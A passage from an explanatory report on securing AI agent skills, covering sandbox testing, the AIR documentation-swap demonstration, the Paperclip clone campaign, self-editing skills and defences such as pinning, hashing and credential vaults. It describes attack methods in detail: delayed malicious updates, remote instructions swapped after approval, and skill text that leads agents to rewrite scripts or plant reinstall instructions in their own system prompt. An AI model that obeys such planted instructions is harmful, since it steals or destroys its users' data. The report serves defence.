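Other skills misuse access they need for their advertised job. *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) describes a skill that writes a report and mails it to the person named in the task. A malicious version also mails that person the user's credential file. Both messages go to an approved address, so neither breaks SkillDetonate's confidentiality rule. A search for canary tokens could still catch this theft if the credential file contained one, but it wouldn't catch the skill sending a confidential report with no token in it.

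Broad access can be a risk even when a skill's author is honest. Pandey and colleagues cite a study in which most of 473 popular skills had some configuration that made them carry out a malicious action. That study searched for harmful configurations, so the result doesn't describe the skills' normal behaviour.

### The same message for two users

These cases have a common cause, which is that neither canary tokens nor monitors contain information about what the user wanted. A canary token can reveal the theft of a planted secret, and a monitor can detect actions its rules forbid.

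A hypothetical skill, `send-forecast`, emails a company's sales forecast to "the usual reviewers", a list that includes Dana, an outside accountant. Ana asks the agent to send the forecast to everyone who checks the budget. Her colleague Ben asks it to send the forecast to his own team. In both cases, the agent uses the skill, which emails the same file to Dana.

| Evidence | Ana's request | Ben's request |
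| --- | --- | --- |
| File opened | `forecast.xlsx` | `forecast.xlsx` |
| Server contacted | The company's mail service | The company's mail service |
| Recipient | Dana | Dana |
| Canary tokens in credential files | Untouched | Untouched |
| What the user wanted | Dana checks the budget and should get the file | Only Ben's team should get the file |
| Result | Correct | A leak of confidential figures |

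The network call is identical for Ana's message and Ben's, so a rule based on the call alone must either approve Dana's address and allow the leak or block it and stop Ana's work. The check also has to include the request, which is possible in a sandbox because the tester writes the request and can decide beforehand who should receive what.

### Comparing runs with and without the skill

If the agent emails Dana only when the skill is present, the tester knows that the skill caused it. SkillSentry, from Li and colleagues, runs each task with and without the skill, both in an ordinary environment and in one that contains an extra decoy. It flags the skill only if the agent completes an action that doesn't happen without the skill, can be traced to the skill's files and isn't needed for the skill's advertised job.

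On two benchmarks containing both malicious and harmless skills, SkillSentry caught about 95% to 96% of the malicious ones and flagged an average of 3.2% of the harmless ones. When Li and colleagues removed the comparison with the no-skill run, it flagged an average of 10% of the harmless ones. The rates on the two benchmarks were exactly 8% and 12%, which suggests samples as small as 25 harmless skills per benchmark, so the size of the comparison's benefit is uncertain. SkillSentry also caught 76% of skills disguised with a method like PhantomSkill's. Li and colleagues report no separate results for dependency steering or biased advice.

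The comparison should work well for steered packages if the tester reads the code the agent writes and notices the unfamiliar package name. Even Phi-4-mini, the model hardest to steer with the optimised wording, named the target package in 35% of its answers to the generated requests. At that rate, the package has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in the answers to seven independent requests of the same kind (1 − 0.65⁷).

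A difference alone doesn't prove malice, because a useful skill is supposed to change what the agent does. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) compared agents with and without skills at finding flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The skills significantly changed the agents' reasoning or actions in six of seven configurations. When a skill might bias advice, comparing runs with and without it may reveal two different recommendations, but the tester still has to work out which is better.

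### Checking packages separately

A tester can collect every package name from the agent's code, installation commands and lists of required packages, then check whether each package exists, how old it is and who publishes it. The tester can also scan an unfamiliar package or run it in a separate sandbox to see what it does. *Trust Me, Import This* didn't test any of these checks against dependency steering.

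The lookup should cover the agent's output as well as the skill's files. The attack failed completely when the researchers removed the package's name from the skill or reduced it to initials, so the skill has to convey the name somehow. But some disguised forms of the name still worked, and a simple text search of the files could miss them.

It's a warning sign if the agent names a package that doesn't exist, because an attacker could register the name after the test. But the model may have invented the name by mistake. With an ordinary skill and no attack, Phi-4-mini's rate of inventing packages reached 32% on one set of requests. Running the same requests without the skill helps separate the model's own mistakes from steering by the skill. If the package exists but is new, looking it up won't reliably show whether an attacker or an honest programmer published it, so the tester should ask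 why the agent didn't use an established one.

### Checking behaviour against the purpose and the task

SkillSentry compares what a skill does with its advertised purpose. This check caught a test skill called Mission Control, which claimed to be a read-only dashboard. When SkillSentry ran it, the skill's setup script made a shared log folder writable by every user on the machine. This contradicted the skill's description, and the folder's permissions didn't change without the skill.

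*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) tested a related method, which gives a language model structured evidence of how a skill departs from its declared behaviour. In a test that included only 44 real malicious skills, the method had an F1 score of 0.68, compared with 0.47 for a model that read only the skill's content and 0.26 for a rule-based scanner. These scores cover malicious skills in general, not specifically those whose harm looks like ordinary work.

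These methods depend on a description that the skill's author wrote. "Sends forecasts to the usual reviewers" is an accurate description of `send-forecast`, but it doesn't reveal that Ben wanted to keep the file within his team. A malicious author can also write a description vague enough to cover almost anything.

Gao and colleagues instead check each outgoing transfer against the individual task. Before the run, a language model turns the task into three conditions: the right recipient, the right kind of content and no more sending than the task requires. Fixed code then applies these conditions, so the skill can't use persuasive text to get around them during the run.

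In tests on pairs of malicious and harmless skills from published collections, a fixed list of approved addresses let through 75% of the attempted attacks, including every attempt that used the task's own recipient. The check against the task stopped every attempted attack and blocked no harmless run.

That success depended on the researchers specifying the correct recipient, a way to validate the content and a limit on the amount sent, which an ordinary user may not do. They tested only outgoing transfers, so the result doesn't extend to steered packages or bad advice that the agent gives directly to the user. A report with false figures could also pass if the validation covers only its format. A tester can do a similar check by hand, writing down the expected recipients, files and number of messages before each run and then comparing them with the log.

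### What a human reviewer can add

A reviewer can check whether the result is what the user wanted, which may require knowledge of the subject. Someone testing a coding skill should know which packages programmers normally use for the job, and someone testing a health-statistics skill needs a correct figure to compare with the answer. Tasks with known answers make this easier, because the reviewer can spot an error without guessing what the skill's author intended.

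Zhao and colleagues reviewed flagged skills by hand but didn't measure how often reviewers miss steered packages or biased advice. *Trust Me, Import This* didn't test human reviewers either. Until someone measures this, a tester should check several outputs in detail, and the person who will use the skill should help decide whether the outputs are right.

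## Keeping an approved skill safe in use

A verdict covers only the version of the files that the tester ran. After approval, the skill's author can publish a new version, someone can rewrite a web page the skill relies on, or the agent can edit the skill's scripts while using them. Researchers documented all three between June and August 2026.

### A web page that changed after approval

The security firm AIR built a skill called `brand-landingpage` for designing a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. The skill contained no malicious code, but it instructed the agent to set up Stitch by following the documentation at a web address that belonged to AIR. According to The Hacker News (2026), the address at first led to the real Stitch documentation, and every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe.

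AIR then made the skill look popular. It submitted the skill to a public collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), and the collection accepted it after a few days. AIR also ran an Instagram ad aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the documentation with a page containing instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, which the firm used to count the agents it reached.

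Nobody has confirmed AIR's count of roughly 26,000, and AIR had a commercial reason to make the danger look large because it was launching its own managed skill marketplace. The method is better established. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) followed the submission and review on GitHub and found the skill file still available there in September, three months after AIR published its report.

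A sandbox test before the swap would have shown no harm, because the page was still harmless. Comparing hashes afterwards would not have helped either, since the skill's files never changed. But the log of an early test would have shown the agent going to a site that Google doesn't own to read Google's documentation. A tester can look up the owner of every address in the log, so Hoppe seems too pessimistic in thinking that anyone who doesn't already know Stitch's real address has no chance of noticing this.

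### Clones that turned malicious

In August 2026, the security company Zenity reported a campaign on skills.sh, the registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The attacker had copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and waited before adding anything harmful. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives the dates:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| July 2 | The attacker copies Paperclip's public code repository under a similar name |
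| July 5 | The copied skills appear on skills.sh with harmless files, and one already shows 2,264 installs |
| July 6 | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the repository |
| July 11 | A new setup guide, placed in seven folders, has the agent download and run a program that steals credentials |
| July 13 and 20 | The attacker publishes two related packages on PyPI, and defenders spot each within two hours |
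| August 1 | Zenity finds the skills, which are still on the registry's trending list |
| August 2 | Vercel and GitHub remove them within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

By then the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs for this family of skills. That total adds up the installs of every skill in the family, so someone who installed six of them counts six times. Zenity doesn't know how many victims there were.

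The skills remained malicious for about three weeks, while someone noticed the same attacker's packages in less than two hours. A common precaution with packages is to wait a week before accepting a new version in case others find a problem, but someone who did this with the skills after July 11 would still have installed the malicious version.

The main skill files described legitimate tasks, and the agent opened the setup guide only when Paperclip needed installing or starting. A tester who had already set up Paperclip in the sandbox might therefore have missed the attack.

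Zenity (2026) also describes a malicious skill that gained over 250,000 installs and went undetected for several months.

### Skills that the agent rewrites

An agent that can write files can change a skill after installation without outside help. In *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added text to the SKILL.md files of ordinary skills with harmless code, which led the agent to edit the skills' scripts. A code scan finds nothing in such a skill because the malicious code doesn't exist until the agent writes it.

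The researchers tried 12 kinds of harm with five models. They counted an attack as successful only if the edited script caused the intended harm when they ran it again in a sandbox. The average success rate ranged from 19% for Qwen3-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 44% for GPT-5. Success rates also varied widely between attacks. Sonnet 4.6 never added code that downloaded a program or sent data to an outside server, but it added code that deleted local files in 46% of attempts and code that slowed the skill down in 82%.

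Of two detectors that look for manipulative text, one missed 86% of these skills, and the other missed only 2.5% but flagged 56% of the harmless originals. A sandbox test can reveal the edit if the tester compares the skill's files before and after the run. But at these success rates, the agent often won't make the edit in a single run.

Chen and colleagues propose storing skills so that the agent can't change them. The operating system makes the skill's folder read-only, and a monitor blocks attempts to copy the skill's code elsewhere for editing. In a test with the model Qwen3.6-35B, this cut the success rate from 41.6% to zero. Telling the agent in its system prompt not to modify skills only cut it to 21.4%.

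Read-only storage seems to interfere little with harmless skills. Only 1 of 300 changed its own code during a run, when the agent was working around a faulty file path, and all 300 still completed their tasks with the protection on. Among 15,067 skills with scripts, the researchers found 11 whose instructions called for edits to the skill itself. Eight of those only needed settings such as account details, which the user could supply another way.

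The zero applies to attacks that alter the skill's existing code. Neither part of the defence stops an agent from writing a new program elsewhere on the machine.

Read-only storage also doesn't suit agents that write and improve their own skills. *EvoSkill Injection* (2026) tested such agents and found that malicious skills stayed in their collections and that they used them repeatedly. Extra safety instructions made harmful responses less common but did not keep malicious skills out of the collection. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that no skill change during a session. If a person approves an edit, the result counts as a new skill and needs a new check before the next session. A log records the hashes from before and after the edit and the person's decision.

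### Pinning, checking and retesting

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, has a list of risks for skills called the Agentic Skills Top 10. Version 1.0 came out on August 17, 2026, according to *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 explained* by Adversa AI, which sells security products and helped review the list. One entry, "Update Drift", covers skills that change or fall out of date after installation. Another, "Untrusted External Instructions", covers cases like AIR's. The guidance is still changing. An earlier draft had no separate entry for external instructions, and OWASP hasn't yet assigned severity scores to the entries in version 1.0.

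The first step is pinning, which means using one exact copy of a skill until someone approves another. The safest way is to keep the tested folder in storage that the user controls. Pinning only the version number is less safe, because an author may be able to publish different files under the same number. Adversa AI recommends pinning the packages a skill installs as well, and turning off any feature that reloads changed skills during a session.

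The next step is to check the hashes before the agent starts each run. The check should compare the list of files as well as their contents, because an attacker can add a harmful file without changing the old ones. The recorded hashes should be stored where the agent can't write. Keeping the skill in read-only storage then prevents changes between the check and when the agent loads it.

Hashes don't cover instructions on a web page, so the user can refuse skills that need such instructions or freeze the page. To freeze it, the user saves the version that the tester reviewed in the skill's folder and changes the link to point to the saved copy. The edited folder then needs its own test and hashes. Adversa AI also describes recording the page's hash and checking it each time the skill loads, and the check fails if the page is missing or redirects unexpectedly. If AIR's users had frozen the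 original Stitch documentation, the later swap would not have affected them.

A skill should be retested whenever it changes, and also when the agent gets a new model, a new version or wider permissions. If the skill has changed, the tester can first compare the old and new files, then write tasks that use the changed instructions. Each retest should start on a clean machine. One of the malicious programs in the Paperclip campaign ran only once in each working folder, so it would have looked harmless in a second test in the same folder.

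The tester should also run skills together. Several of the cloned Paperclip skills contained no harmful command but directed the agent to another skill, which led to the malicious setup guide. Zenity also found a skill that uninstalls Claude's own tool for creating skills and secretly takes its place. A sandbox without that tool would have nothing for the skill to replace.

Testing every pair in a collection of 20 skills would take 190 runs, or about eight hours at SkillDetonate's average speed. It is more practical to load the user's whole collection into one sandbox, run everyday tasks, and then separately test any skills that mention each other.

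| Step | What it breaks | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pin the version | Automatic updates, including security fixes | A version that was already malicious when the user pinned it |
| Check hashes before each run | Skills that save notes or settings in their own folder | Changes to web pages and online services |
| Refuse or freeze remote instructions | Documentation that needs to stay current | Live data, such as a weather report, that contains text the agent may obey |
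| Retest after any change | Quick updates, since each new version has to wait for a test | Behaviour that the new test doesn't trigger |
| Retest skills in combination | Adding a skill without rechecking the others | Rare combinations and tasks nobody tried |

Because pinning also blocks security fixes, someone has to check for new versions regularly. For one person, a monthly check is a reasonable start, plus an immediate check after any report of a flaw. Skills that depend on live services also need an occasional retest even when their files haven't changed, because a change in the server's responses may change how the agent behaves.

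### Limiting the damage of a missed skill

Some malicious skills will pass every test, so the user's real machine needs limits too. The most basic limit is to give the agent fewer permissions. For example, a user could set up one agent for email and another for programming, each with only the accounts it needs. Deleting data, publishing anything or making a payment should require a person's approval. Adversa AI also recommends blocking changes to the agent's memory and standing instructions unless the user allows them.

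These limits also help when no skill is malicious. Adversa AI collected nine public incidents involving coding agents between June 2025 and July 2026, including wiped drives and a deleted production database. In each, a legitimate tool had too much access and too little containment.

An egress allowlist restricts which addresses the machine can contact. In the Paperclip campaign, the stolen credentials went to a lookalike web address that would not have been on such a list. The attacker started using another address on July 30. Blocking only the first address would have missed the second, but an allowlist would have stopped both. The drawback is that new services fail until someone approves them. An allowlist also can't stop data from leaving through an approved service, as when a skill blind-copies emails to an outsider. It would probably not have blocked the malicious Paperclip code itself,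 which was on GitHub, a site many programmers have to allow.

### Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

A malicious skill can't copy an API key that the agent never holds. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a system that keeps keys in a separate vault in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. The agent names the service it wants to use, and software outside the agent's environment adds the key to the request. The vault should add each key only to requests to the service it belongs to.

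The researchers ran 16 checks from inside the agent's environment. They found no keys in its environment variables or in 12 common locations for credential files. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the program making it had no key. They then contacted three services that send back whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained a key. OpenAI's service rejected a request because it included no login, which suggests the vault had not sent it the GitHub key.

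All 16 checks gave the expected result, but the test was small. The researchers also work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault. They didn't run a malicious skill, and they left out some harder cases, such as a server that redirects a request to another address. One connection, to an economic data service, failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request. The failure exposed nothing, but it shows that a vault can break legitimate skills.

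A vault protects a key from theft better than from misuse. If the GitHub key allows deletion, a skill that can't read the key could still get the agent to delete a repository. Kenney and colleagues rated several risks on a 25-point scale before and after adding the vault. Their rating for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but their rating for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the difference makes sense. The user should still give keys in a vault narrow permissions and replace them regularly.

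Canary tokens are also more useful on a live machine once the real keys are in a vault, because any key left in the usual files is then fake. The program in the Paperclip campaign checked 127 locations on Mac and Linux, including common places for cloud and SSH keys, so it would probably have picked up a canary token.

Tracebit (2026) offers an OpenClaw skill that sets up five kinds of canary: cloud keys, SSH keys, browser cookies, login details and an email address. About every 30 minutes, the agent checks the user's inbox for alerts. It investigates any it finds without changing anything, then waits for a person before going further. Tracebit says that canaries caught all three attacks in a 48-hour experiment while standard defences caught none, but this is weak evidence because the test was small and the vendor ran it.

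A compromised agent would be reading the alerts about its own compromise, so it is safer to send them to a phone or an account that the agent can't access. Tracebit's skill also installs a program and reads email, so it needs the same testing as any other skill. Canaries only give a warning after someone has used a stolen credential, and by then the thief may have real data too.

### Removing a malicious skill

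When a registry deletes a skill, copies on users' machines keep working. TechRadar reports that Zenity warned people who installed the Paperclip clones that they have to remove them by hand. Zenity adds that the instructions may also remain in other code repositories and on sites that collect skills.

Deleting a skill's folder may not be enough. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) warns that changes to an agent's memory or settings can outlast the skill. Zenity found one skill that has the agent add an instruction to its system prompt to reinstall the skill if someone deletes it.

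A removal plan works best if the user writes it before anything goes wrong. It depends on an up-to-date list of installed skills, with each skill's version, hash, location and installation date. These steps are a reasonable order for one machine:

1. Stop the agent and disconnect the machine from the network.
2. Save the skill's folder, the agent's transcripts and the network logs as evidence.
3. From another machine, cancel and replace every password, key and login session that the agent could reach.
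4. Find and delete every copy of the skill, including copies in projects and plugins.
5. Check the agent's memory, settings and hooks, along with the machine's startup programs and scheduled jobs.
6. If the skill ran malware, erase the machine and restore it from a backup made before the installation.

Using a different machine to replace secrets is important because malware on the first one could steal the new ones too. Zenity recommends treating the agent and its machine as compromised if the malicious program ran, and replacing the credentials within its reach if nobody can rule that out. Replacing credentials can take hours for someone with many accounts, which is another reason to give the agent access to only a few. It also can't recover files an attacker has already copied.

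A user who can't tell whether a skill ran can search the network logs for the addresses in the published report. Finding nothing is reassuring only if the logs cover the whole period since installation.

### Registry, employer or user

A registry can test a skill once for all users and withdraw it at the source. It can also see what else the same account has published. If skills.sh had run each new version of the Paperclip clones in a sandbox, it might have found the attack on July 11, since Zenity later observed the theft that way. But a registry doesn't know which agent, tasks and other skills each user has. ClawHub rescans active skills every day, but a rescan that only reads the files would have found nothing new in AIR's skill after the swap.

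An employer knows which agents its staff use and what those agents can access, so it can test skills in that setup, keep approved copies and block the rest. Some products already support part of this. With Palo Alto Networks' *Submit a Skill for Scanning*, for example, a company uploads a skill and gets an "Allowed" or "Blocked" verdict based on the company's own security rules. This service only analyses the files, so the company would still need a sandbox.

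Individual users know best whether a result is what they wanted, but many can't run a sandbox. AIR aimed its ad at marketers and designers, who can't reasonably be expected to set up a virtual machine and read its logs. Zenity's free service, AI Total, could help them by running a submitted skill with a live agent and fake credentials, then giving a verdict. But its agent and tasks may differ from the user's, and its verdict goes out of date like any other.

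The registry should test every new version, and the employer should repeat the test with its own agents and decide when to update. Users can then focus on checking results and reporting anything odd. Someone who works alone also has to do the employer's part, which is much easier with only a few skills.

### Curated sources and open registries

The security company Trail of Bits argues that scanners can't make open registries safe and that organisations should use curated collections. Its article *The sorry state of skill distribution* describes four malicious skills that the company's researchers built to test the scanners of ClawHub, Cisco and skills.sh. Between them, the skills got past every scanner. Three took less than an hour to devise and build, and the fourth took a few hours. Some hid the harmful part in content that the scanners didn't read properly, and one presented a dangerous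 setting as ordinary company policy.

Trail of Bits gives several reasons why better scanners won't solve the problem. An attacker can keep changing a skill until it passes a public scanner. Scanning every file with a strong model is expensive, so scanners use weaker models or skip material. The same instruction can be useful in one company and harmful in another. Even Anthropic's skills for Office documents include a script that loads extra code into another program, which Trail of Bits considers about as suspicious as a skill can look.

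The four skills show that a motivated attacker can beat these scanners, but not how often real malicious skills do so. The stronger argument for a curated source is that it gives a named person control over which skills to admit and when to update them. That person would have had to approve an update like the one on July 11 before it reached anyone.

A curated collection is only as reliable as its curator's review of each skill. AIR's skill got into a well-known collection that many users would have called curated, because its maintainers accepted the submission. A curator should therefore check who owns the addresses in a skill, run the skill in a sandbox and keep a fixed copy, instead of relying on a quick reading. Trail of Bits publishes its own collection, and Anthropic lets organisations manage which plugins their staff can use.

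Limiting employees to approved skills gives them less choice and slower access. A team that approves ten skills a week would have about 500 after a year, less than 1% of the 67,453 that Koc and colleagues counted on ClawHub. Updates also have to wait for review, including those that fix security flaws. If the wait is too long, employees may install skills on their own, and the company will have neither tested those skills nor recorded their installation.

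A company can reduce the delay by reviewing security fixes first and giving shorter reviews to skills that contain only text and need no network access, though even these need a sandbox run. Hoppe prefers to avoid the problem by writing his own skills, which is realistic for a short set of instructions like `summarize-changes` but much less so for a skill with many scripts.
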